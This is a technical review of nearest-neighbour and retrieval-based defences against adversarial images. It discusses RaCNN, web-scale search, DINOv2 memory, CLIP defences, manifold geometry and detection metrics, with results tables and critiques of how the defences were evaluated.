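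Zhao and Cho tested two kinds of attacker. The "direct" attacker has access to everything except the database and the search. The "retrieval" attacker targets the network behind the search, trying to make the search return the wrong neighbours. The table gives accuracy under the retrieval attack for the version with ten neighbours and local mixup. Perturbation size is the mean squared change per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.0002 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.014. Iterative FGSM applies the FGSM step repeatedly.

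| Dataset | Attack | Mean squared change | Ordinary network | RaCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.0002 | 7.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM | 0.00008 | 2.6% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | None | 0 | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.0002 | 42.1% | 68.7% |
| SVHN | Iterative FGSM | 0.00008 | 35.5% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet (top five guesses) | None | 0 | 89.0% | 77.7% |
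| ImageNet (top five guesses) | FGSM | 0.0002 | 13.1% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet (top five guesses) | Iterative FGSM | 0.00004 | 1.8% | 17.7% |

RaCNN did far worse on ImageNet, even though an answer there counted as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Zhao and Cho trained RaCNN's feature extractor separately from the one used for the search. To save training time on ImageNet, they used the same extractor for both, so a change that misled the search also distorted the representations used to weight the neighbours.

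Neither attack went through the whole system. Zhao and Cho didn't test an attacker who knew the database and tried to mislead the search, the weights and the final classifier together. They thought the lack of a gradient through the search made RaCNN more robust. But some attacks don't need that gradient, and the sigmoid and ASK attacks on DkNN used a substitute for it.

### What billions of images bought

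Dubey and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures with ten steps of PGD and an L2 budget of 6% of the image's L2 norm. For an image whose pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, this allows a typical change of 0.03 per value, about twice the largest FGSM change in the table above. They made the gray-box images by attacking ResNet-50 itself, and the black-box images by attacking ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. Neither attack took the neighbour search into account. The defended results below all use diversity-based weights.

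| Database | Clean images | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 50 billion social-media images, chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| 1 billion social-media images, chosen by hashtag | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.28 million images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |

With the best database, the defense recovered more than 42 points of accuracy under the gray-box attack but lost 8 points on clean images. The gray-box and black-box attacks did almost equal damage without the defense, but with it the black-box attack did much less. This suggests that perturbations computed on one network can change another network's label without moving its representation of the image very far, so most of the nearest neighbours stay the same.

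Accuracy on clean images still fell to 47.1% when the defender searched the ImageNet pictures the network had been trained on instead of web images. Weighting made almost no difference on this database: uniform weights gave 28.5% under the gray-box attack and diversity-based weights 28.6%. The network had trained on these images, so it was probably confident about nearly all of them, which would make their confidence-based weights nearly equal. On the billion-image database, the same change of weights raised gray-box accuracy from 41.5% to 46.2%. Dubey and colleagues report in their supplement that this fell to 43.7% when each neighbour voted only for its top class.

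"Defense Against Adversarial Images Using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search" describes its defense as at least as effective as the alternatives, and better than the state of the art against gray-box attacks. Its gray-box lead is small, since averaging the network's predictions over several crops of the image reached 45.6% accuracy, only 0.6 points lower, without a database. Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture out of small patches of other pictures, scored 61.8% under the black-box attack, 3 points above the web search, though its clean accuracy was only 41.4%. RaCNN, which used the smaller ResNet-18, scored 60.9% on clean images and 25.9% under the gray-box attack.

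Dubey and colleagues add that many of the remaining errors are between similar classes, such as a golden retriever labelled as a Labrador. They argue that counting these as successful attacks overstates the threat, because someone who wants an objectionable image to pass as harmless usually needs a label from an unrelated class. This is a fair point about the 53.8% of gray-box images that the defense got wrong, but they only tested attacks meant to produce any wrong label, so the results don't show how often an attacker could get a chosen, unrelated one.

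### Size, selection and depth

Accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time the database doubled in size, on clean images and at every attack strength tested. Because this pattern is log-linear, each further point requires more images than the last, and going from 1 billion to 2 billion images adds only about as much accuracy as going from 100 million to 200 million.

The 50-billion-image database did worse than the billion-image one on every measure, by 0.5 points on clean images and by 9.6 under the black-box attack, although by that rule it should have done much better, being between five and six doublings larger. Dubey and colleagues had picked the billion images by hashtag, keeping only those with at least one of 1,500 tags that match ImageNet classes. At equal size, databases chosen this way beat random ones by 1 to 4 points. They had also compressed the 50 billion images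 more heavily to save space. The effect of selection looks too small to cancel five doublings, so the compression probably lowered accuracy a good deal.

Accuracy rose with the number of neighbours, $K$, up to about 50 and then levelled off. Tests of $K$, database size and layer showed similar trends with FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

They also tried searching with features from four layers of ResNet-50. Later layers gave higher accuracy overall. Earlier layers lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew, as Papernot and McDaniel's argument for early layers would predict, but their features also respond to differences unrelated to the class. In the extreme case, Zhao and Cho noted, a search on raw pixels would hardly be affected by an imperceptible attack but would often return the wrong kind of picture.

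Compression may exaggerate the weakness of the early layers. The earliest layer tested outputs about 800,000 values (256 × 56 × 56), and the latest about 100,000. Dubey and colleagues reduced both to 256, so the early layer lost a larger share of its detail. They used the latest of the four layers and suggested that future work combine several depths, as DkNN does.

### Attacks that know about the neighbours

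Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks for an attacker who knows the defense and has a database $\hat{D}_A$ to imitate it with. Both attacks first find the image's 50 nearest neighbours in that database.

The *prediction attack* combines two directions. The first is the ordinary PGD direction, which raises the network's loss $L$ on the image $x$. For the second, the attacker works out which pixel changes would make the network misclassify each neighbour, then applies those changes to $x$.

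$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big[ \nabla_x L(h(x), y) + \gamma \sum_{x' \in \hat{D}_{A,K}(x)} \nabla_{x'} L(h(x'), y) \Big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\varepsilon$ the step size. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and 50 neighbours, the second part has 2.5 times the weight of an average neighbour's gradient. The attacker chooses the list of neighbours at the start and does not update it as the image changes.

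The *feature-space attack* leaves the labels out and goes for the search itself, through the function $g$ that computes the representation:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big[ \sum_{x' \in \hat{D}_{A,K}(x)} \nabla_{x'} \| g(x') - g(x) \|_2^2 \Big]$$

The aim is presumably to move the image's representation away from its original neighbours so that the search returns others. The printed formula doesn't obviously do that, because it takes the gradient with respect to the neighbours' pixels and adds it to the image. If $g$ were linear, this step would move the image towards its neighbours, since the direction that moves a neighbour $x'$ away from the image $x$ also moves $x$ towards $x'$. Either the formula contains an error or the attack works for a reason the paper doesn't explain.

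When the attacker used the defender's own database of a billion images, the defense had only limited robustness to both attacks, and Dubey and colleagues say it breaks in this white-box setting. They then tested a weaker attacker, using the feature-space attack and a defense database of 500 million images.

In one experiment, the attacker held a random part of the defender's images, and accuracy fell as that part grew. An attacker with 10% of the images would hold, on average, about 5 of the 50 that the defense uses. In the other experiment, the attacker always had 500 million images, and only the overlap with the defender's images changed. The defense remained effective while the overlap was small, but accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew. The second experiment is more informative because it keeps the number of attacker images constant. It suggests that accuracy fell in the first experiment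 more because the attacker had the same images as the defender than because it had many.

This sharp dependence on overlap is odd, because two sets of 500 million images from the same website, chosen by the same hashtags, should contain very similar pictures. A photograph's 50 nearest neighbours in one set should be close to its 50 nearest in the other, and the attacker uses the defender's own feature extractor. An attack that moved the image to another part of feature space should therefore work about as well with either set. The dependence may have more to do with the ten-step attack and its peculiar gradient than with the value of a private database. Later attacks on neighbour votes might do better, but Sitawarin and Wagner tested theirs only on a small MNIST version of this defense.

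### Can the defender keep the images secret?

Dubey and colleagues base their argument for the defense on the overlap result. They concede that hiding the database is "security-by-obfuscation" and fails against an attacker who knows everything. But they argue that in real settings an attacker would struggle to assemble the same hundreds of millions of images, and that the defender could also randomise the collection.

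Cryptographers have long followed the opposite rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in the nineteenth century: a system should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The image database would make a poor key. A good key is short, random and quick to replace if it leaks. The database is enormous and comes from public web pages, and anyone who knows which classes the system recognises can guess roughly how the defender chose the images. Replacing it would mean collecting and processing hundreds of millions of new images.

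Randomising the search helps less than it seems to. A defender could search a fresh random half of the collection for each query. By the log-linear rule, this would lose only the accuracy gained from one doubling of the collection, which is acceptable. But an attacker who has the whole collection has every image that any random half could contain, and can average over many halves while building the attack.

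An attacker may not need the database. One who can query the system can use a decision-based attack such as the boundary attack, which uses only the output label. Zhao and Cho ran the boundary attack on their network, RaCNN, and found it more robust to that attack than to any other they tried. This is evidence for the defender, but it comes from an early attack on a different system, and query-based attacks have improved since. An attack that only shifts an image's features, like the PGD attack on DINOv2 in *Robustness Tokens*, doesn't need any stored images either.

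Keeping the database secret makes attacks harder, which may be useful to a company that moderates uploads, but the defender still can't put a figure on robustness. The 46.2% accuracy applies to an attacker who ignores the neighbour search. Accuracy against an attacker who takes the search into account depends on how much of the database has leaked, which the defender can't measure.

### Smaller databases, better features

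Classification by retrieval has since returned for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) uses a fixed network such as DINOv2 or CLIP to compute representations of a dataset such as ImageNet, stores them with their labels, and classifies new images by their neighbours. Knowledge can then be added by storing more images, without retraining.

Braakman (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, turned this kind of memory into a defense. It keeps DINOv2 frozen and compares the input's representation $e$ with at most 50,000 stored training images $k_i$, using cosine similarity $s_i$. In place of a hard cut-off at the nearest few, it weights every stored image with a softmax and blends the result with the original representation:

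$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_i w_i k_i, \qquad e_{\text{blend}} = (1 - \alpha)\, e + \alpha\, \hat{e}$$

A small trained classifier labels the blend. With $\alpha = 0$ there is no retrieval, and with $\alpha = 1$ the classifier's input comes only from stored images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest image. In principle, every step has a gradient, so an attacker can run PGD through the whole system. Braakman did so with 50 steps, and used up to 5,000 queries to run the Square attack, which changes random square regions of the image and needs no gradient. Both attacks in the table have an L-infinity budget.

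| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Clean images | PGD | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0 | 82.1% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 80.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 79.0% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 80.1% | 74.7% | 38.0% |

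With DINOv2, 50 stored images per class gave 79.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, against the 47.1% that Dubey and colleagues got from ResNet-50 features and the full training set. The comparison is loose, because Braakman also trains a classifier on the retrieved representations, but it suggests that the billions of web images used in 2019 partly made up for weaker features. In the thesis, accuracy under PGD stopped improving once the memory held about 2,000 ImageNet images, or two per class. The abstract reports 80.1% clean and 64.7% adversarial accuracy on ImageNet, but in the table of results 80.1% is the clean figure for CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet figure is 79.0%.

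The jump from 0.0% to 64.7% between $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 1$ is unlikely to be a gain in robustness. At 0.99, the image's own representation makes up only 1% of the blend, so changing it alone could hardly alter the blend's direction. But Braakman found that clean and attacked blends were strongly similar only at $\alpha = 1$. The attack at 0.99 must therefore have also changed which images were retrieved, and the same attacked images would probably mislead a system that relies on retrieval alone.

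A likelier explanation is that PGD loses its gradient when the 1% disappears. Braakman tested temperatures from one thousandth down to one millionth. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.00001 and the two closest stored images have similarities of 0.80 and 0.79. The second image's weight is then about $e^{-1000}$ of the first's. A computer rounds that to zero, so the gradient is also zero, as it is when neighbours' votes are simply counted. At larger temperatures, where the gradient survives, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Braakman instead thinks a sharp softmax keeps the perturbation from changing the weights, and the temperature results alone can't rule that out.

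The Square attack results also suggest that the system hides its gradients. The attack uses no information about the system's internals, yet it lowered accuracy more than PGD did at $\alpha = 1$, by 5 points on ImageNet and 37 on CIFAR-100. Braakman gives the detection of hidden gradients as the main reason to run such attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack in the same tests was too weak to be informative, since it left the undefended ImageNet network at 64.0% accuracy, while PGD left it at zero. The ImageNet results therefore support only an upper bound of 59.2% on accuracy under attack, measured on 250 images, and an attacker who computed gradients at a higher temperature would probably lower accuracy further. For the same reason, Braakman's comparison with adversarially trained networks doesn't establish an advantage for retrieval, even though retrieval held up better as the PGD budget grew.

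Gradient attacks can be made a sounder test of retrieval systems. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* trains a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict each image patch's distance to its nearest stored neighbours, and computes attack gradients through that prediction. Its defense scores several slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median, so it doesn't rely on the search being hard to differentiate. This helps because an attack tuned to one alignment with the network's grid of patches is weaker at another. The paper also trains a second small network to move attacked features back towards clean ones.

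### CLIP and databases of attacks

CLIP, which places images and sentences in one shared feature space, is a kind of nearest-neighbour classifier. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as labelling an image by retrieving the text description closest to the image's representation. Each class has one stored sentence, which an attacker can't alter. This doesn't protect CLIP, because the attacker can follow the gradient to move the image's representation towards the wrong sentence.

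Image retrieval with CLIP features is also vulnerable to adversarial queries. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested retrieval on photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris, with 70 queries for each city and collections of about 5,000 and 6,300 images. Attacks on the query greatly degraded the results of the baseline models, but not those of CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned without labels. The fine-tuned models also kept good accuracy on clean queries, in some cases close to that of the original CLIP. The collections stayed the same, so the robustness came from training the feature extractor.

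Most of the recent test-time defenses for CLIP use no database. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which describes itself as the first of them, assumes that an adversarial image sits in a small misleading region. The defender therefore alters the suspect image to push its representation as far as possible from where it started. This change can be larger than the attacker's because it doesn't have to be invisible. Su and Balogh's *ATAC* (2025) makes altered copies of the image, measures how the representation drifts across them, and uses the direction of the drift to correct it if the copies agree well enough. They report robustness nearly 50% higher on average than earlier methods, but only "nontrivial" robustness against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense.

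*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) criticises such methods for applying the same correction to every input, although the defender doesn't know which images are adversarial or how strong the attack is. Its own method first decides whether to correct an image, then by how much. The criticism also applies to the 2019 web search, which replaced every image with its neighbours, attacked or not, and so lowered clean accuracy by 8 points.

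Other systems keep a database of attacks instead of ordinary pictures. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) uses one to detect adversarial patches, which are conspicuous regions that an attacker pastes into a scene. It retrieves the stored patches most similar to the suspect image and gives them to a vision-language model, which judges whether the image contains an attack. According to the paper, the variety of stored patches should also help against new threats. But similarity search should work best on patches that resemble known ones, so an attacker with access to the database could look for a patch unlike any in it.

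*AdvQDet* (2024) searches for neighbours among the system's own earlier queries. A black-box attacker has to submit many slightly different versions of one picture, so a new query that lies very close to an old one is suspicious. The detector compares queries using CLIP's image encoder, with prompts tuned on adversarial examples. Among the recent tests, its choice of attackers is the most thorough. One attacker uses OARS, which adapts its step size and resamples queries to avoid detection. Another knows the CLIP encoder, and a third knows every detail of the detector but not the classifier behind it.

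The detector cut the success rate of six attacks boosted with OARS to 0%, noticing each attack after at most three queries on average. Against two older detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, the same attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time. Such detectors protect only against attackers who have to query the system repeatedly. Someone who builds the adversarial image on a copy of the network can submit it once, so there is no earlier query for it to resemble.

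## Do adversarial images lie away from natural ones?

Dubey and colleagues assume that attacked images lie off the image manifold, because many of them could not have come from any physical process. This assumption is one of four premises in their argument for the web-image defense.

1. Natural images lie on or near a thin manifold in pixel space.
2. An adversarial change moves an image off that manifold.
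3. The image's nearest stored neighbours in feature space show where the nearest point on the manifold is.
4. That point belongs to the image's true class.

A defense that only flags suspicious images doesn't need the fourth premise. Both kinds of defense need the second premise to hold for every attack an adversary might try, including attacks designed to violate it.

### How thin is the manifold?

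The dimension of a set of images is roughly the number of independent ways to move around inside it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated it for the natural images of each CIFAR-10 class. They then did the same for every input that an ordinary network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence, which they sampled by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variance $\lambda_j$ of the samples along each principal direction:

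$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 2, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0 give about 1.2. The other measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours.

They also tested CLIP on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. In this test, the region for a text prompt contains every input whose similarity to the prompt is at least 0.6, about twice what real photographs typically reach.

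| Network and images | Pixel values | Measure | Natural images of one class | Network's region for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Two neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, scenes | 150,528 | Participation ratio | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| CLIP, scenes | 150,528 | Two neighbours | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

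The first premise is well supported. The two-neighbour estimate is too low when samples are scarce, so natural images may have somewhat more than 20 dimensions, but still far fewer than 3,072.

Salvatore and colleagues think the right-hand column explains adversarial examples. If a network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as this account predicts. The paper's toy model is less convincing as an explanation of tiny changes. As an ellipsoid in the model gains dimensions, its distance from a random point falls from about 22 to about 7 (from about 500 to about 50 when squared). An L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 change of at most 1.7, which is too small to cover that distance.

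### Do ordinary attacks leave the manifold?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural ones, using images whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. They attacked these letters with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, then searched the possible transformations for the generated image closest to each attacked letter. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold equalled the size of the perturbation. This means the attack had moved the image almost at a right angle to the manifold.

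They got the same result on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. Neither experiment tests the fourth premise, because both used information a defender doesn't have. The search in the font experiment held the letter and font at their true values, and the EMNIST experiment used the neighbours of the original image.

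Random noise would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, and 50 neighbours span at most 50 directions. On average, a random change has only 50/784, or 6%, of its squared length in those directions, so about 97% of its length points off the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* measured the angle between FGSM perturbations and the manifold for two circles placed in spaces of different dimension. With the circles in a plane, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with 11% for random directions. With 500 extra dimensions, the figure was 93%, but almost every random direction would also be that close to perpendicular. Attacks do favour perpendicular directions, but in a space as large as that of images they would leave the manifold even if they didn't.

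The same paper calls the number of dimensions in the input space minus the number in the manifold the *codimension*. A 20-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional pixel space has a codimension of 3,052. Ordinary training gives a network almost no information about how to label points off the manifold, and the networks trained on the circles became steadily easier to attack as the codimension grew.

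### Adversarial images on the manifold

An attack can also be made to stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues did this by changing the settings $z$ from which a decoder generates an image, instead of changing the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

They counted a new image as an *on-manifold* adversarial example only if the original image's true label was still the most probable one for it. For the fonts, the decoder was the program that had generated the letters. For real datasets, they trained a generative model on each class. Images from that model should keep the class's label, but this depends on how accurate the model is.

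Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples on every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful to a person, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. They then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before unless the network had adversarial training. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary classifier mistakes that the attacker has searched for. A detector can't flag such an image for being unnatural, since it is as natural as the rest of the test set.

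In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD but returned the point to its own sphere after each step, so that it remained a legitimate member of its class. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

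They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of the spheres. If it mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million puts it within 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a small patch of errors around a pole reaches near to almost every point.

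This limit probably matters less for photographs. The spheres fill all but one of the available dimensions, whereas natural images seem to use only a few dozen. The attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST and lies 6.59 away from the average digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% made errors much closer to the digits, with the nearest only 1.3 away on average. The shape of the data therefore doesn't force digit classifiers to be as fragile as they are.

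### Attacks on defenses that project

Two defenses from 2018 applied the off-manifold argument directly, using a learned model of natural images instead of a database. PixelDefend looks for a highly probable image within a small distance of the suspect one. Defense-GAN replaces the suspect image with the closest one that a generator network can produce. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked both. Its attack on PixelDefend runs the defense's real search but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. The attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

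The attack on Defense-GAN tests the second premise more directly. It searches the generator's outputs for an image that looks like the original digit but gets the wrong label. It found one for every MNIST digit it tried, with an average L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended network. A perfect projection onto the learned manifold would leave these images unchanged, because they are already on it.

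Defense-GAN's actual projection was imperfect and often moved the images somewhere else, which spoiled the attack. A second attack, through the projection itself, succeeded only 45% of the time. Part of the defense's remaining strength therefore came from errors in its projection. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) later removed most of that strength by searching for generated images that still fooled the classifier after small random shifts. In the revised paper, they report that accuracy fell to 3%, compared with 55% under the earlier attack at the same budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists Defense-GAN as broken.

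The 3% figure needs some caution because the attack could make L2 changes of up to 4.0. In Sitawarin and Wagner's tests, changes of that size gave digits visible features of the wrong class, so some of the attacked digits may have actually changed class. The changes averaging 2.1 are better evidence that a learned manifold contains adversarial images.

### Is the nearest neighbour the nearest point?

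A database contains only scattered samples of the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* works out how dense they must be for a nearest-neighbour classifier to withstand attack. Let $r$ be the shortest distance from any natural image to the surface halfway between the classes, and let $\epsilon$ be the attacker's budget. The classifier labels every attacked image correctly if each point on the manifold has a stored example of its class within

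$$\delta \le 2(r - \epsilon)$$

An attacked image is at most $\epsilon$ from its own manifold, so it is at most $\epsilon + \delta$ from a stored example of the right class. Every other class is at least $2r - \epsilon$ away. The nearest stored example therefore has the right class as long as $\epsilon + \delta$ is no larger than $2r - \epsilon$, which rearranges to the condition above. With $r = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the condition requires a stored example within 1 of every natural image.

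The condition depends on the manifold's own dimension, not on the number of pixels, which favours neighbour search. The paper models adversarial training as a classifier that is only guaranteed to be right within a distance $r$ of each training example. Such a classifier needs $\delta \le r - \epsilon$, so its examples must be twice as close together as neighbour search requires. For two flat, parallel classes of dimension $k$, the paper proves that this takes at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for 20 dimensions.

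Even the easier condition is hard to meet. Suppose a class occupies a flat 20-dimensional patch and the defender stores examples on a regular grid. Covering a patch with sides of length $\delta$ takes about 10 million examples. Doubling the sides raises this to about 10 trillion, more than the 50 billion images in the largest web database. A more efficient arrangement would need fewer examples, but the number would still grow exponentially with the dimension.

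When samples from the two spheres are too sparse, a point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.64 from a stored point on the inner sphere and 1.84 from one on its own. A neighbour vote would therefore label almost every outer point "inner" even without an attack. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) still uses distances to separate the spheres, by linking points that are closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41. The inner points all link to one another and the outer points stay isolated, which gives a nearly perfect classifier that also resists attack.

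### Distances that the attacker can change

All these guarantees assume that the attacker and the defender measure distance in the same space. In defenses based on deep features, the attacker's budget limits the change in pixels, but the defender searches by distance between representations. If ten layers can each double the length of a change, a pixel change of 0.1 can become a shift of about 100 in the representation.

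The sampling condition can be written for feature space by replacing $\epsilon$ with the largest shift $s$ that the attacker can cause there, and measuring $r$ there too. Once $s$ exceeds $r$, the right-hand side is negative and no number of stored images can satisfy the condition. A larger database reduces $\delta$ but not $s$, whereas a more robust feature extractor reduces $s$.

Most of the photographs that Sabour and colleagues altered took on the nearest neighbours of a guide image. Such a photograph can be far from the manifold of natural images in pixel space, with noise that no camera would record, while its representation lies among those of ordinary pictures of another class. The neighbour search then returns natural images of the wrong class. Dubey and colleagues show a milder failure. After a perturbation 4% as large as the image, one of the image's five nearest neighbours was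 a picture that belonged to none of the ImageNet classes.

The fourth premise is shaky even without an attacker, because the web search also mislabelled some clean photographs that the network alone got right.

### Evidence from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, give defenders a much better model of natural images than was available in 2018. To purify a suspect image, the defender adds some noise to it and has the model remove the noise, hoping to remove the perturbation too. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether this restores the original. On CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD at a budget of 8/255, purification raised the average L2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64 and lowered a standard measure of visual similarity from 0.965 to 0.796. Although the purified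 images were further from their originals, as a group they resembled the clean images more closely than the attacked ones had.

Estimates of this defense's accuracy under attack have fallen sharply. The first evaluation on CIFAR-10 gave 70.64%, and two later ones with better gradients gave about 46%. A 2025 evaluation that removed the effect of the model's random noise gave 16.8%. Yuezhang and Wei found that this noise changes the output about 170 times as much as changing the input within the attacker's range does, which makes it hard for an attacker to find a useful direction in which to change the input.

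When they fixed the noise, they also found a benefit. Images scattered about 1.0 from a clean image ended up only 0.24 from their common centre after purification. According to their analysis, the model shrinks changes that point off the manifold and largely preserves changes along it. This is what the off-manifold argument predicts, but it also means that purification leaves the on-manifold part of an attack in place.

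Attackers can use diffusion models too. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the region where two classes meet, and generates images that a ResNet-50 mislabels. In feature plots for 12 pairs of classes, these images clustered between the true class and the target class, where natural test errors are also thought to occur. A plot in a few dimensions can distort such positions, and the images are newly generated rather than slightly altered. They still show that an attacker with a good image model can produce errors without adding unnatural noise.

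The second premise, that adversarial images lie away from natural ones, holds for typical attacks in pixel space. An attacker who ignores the manifold of natural images will almost certainly leave it, because nearly every direction leads away from it. This gives a defender something to remove or detect, as the diffusion results confirm. But the premise doesn't rule out an attacker who knows about the defense and either searches along the manifold or moves the image's representation towards another class.

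## How do detectors use neighbours to flag adversarial images?

A detector runs alongside the classifier and decides whether an input looks suspicious, without having to find the right label. The system can then refuse the image or pass it to a person. Typical attacks push images off the manifold of natural images, so an attacked image may have unusual neighbours in feature space, even when those neighbours no longer show what the picture contains.

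*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) sorts detectors by whether they train on adversarial examples or only on clean images, and attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker may have full access to the classifier but doesn't know that a detector is in use. Almost all the results below come from tests against such attackers, so an attacker who knows about the detector may do better.

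### True alarms, false alarms and base rates

The *true positive rate* is the share of attacked images that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean images that it flags. Both depend on the threshold above which a suspicion score leads to a flag. Suppose a detector gives three clean images scores of 1, 2 and 3, and two attacked images scores of 2.5 and 4. A threshold of 2.2 flags both attacked images and one clean image. A threshold of 3.5 flags no clean images but misses one attacked image.

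Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detection threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the attacked image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

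Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, equate AUROC with the detection rate, but the two can differ a great deal. A detector that scores every attacked image above exactly 95% of the clean ones has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches no attacks if the defender can accept false alarms on only 4% of clean images. Another detector might score half the attacks above every clean image and be unable to tell the other half from clean images. It would have an AUROC of only 0.75 but catch half the attacks with no false alarms.

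Low false-alarm rates matter because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a website receives 100,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 attacks and 4,995 clean images, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. For half of the website's alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

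### Neighbours that disagree with the prediction

DkNN flags an image when too many of its neighbours have a label other than the predicted one. It needs no adversarial examples, because it uses clean calibration images to judge how many is too many. The threshold Sitawarin and Wagner tried on MNIST rejected at least 7% of clean digits, about 70 times the 0.1% above.

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, turned DkNN into a detector to compare it with their own. They fed its p-values into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. They trained the regression to separate clean images from attacked ones, so this version does need adversarial examples.

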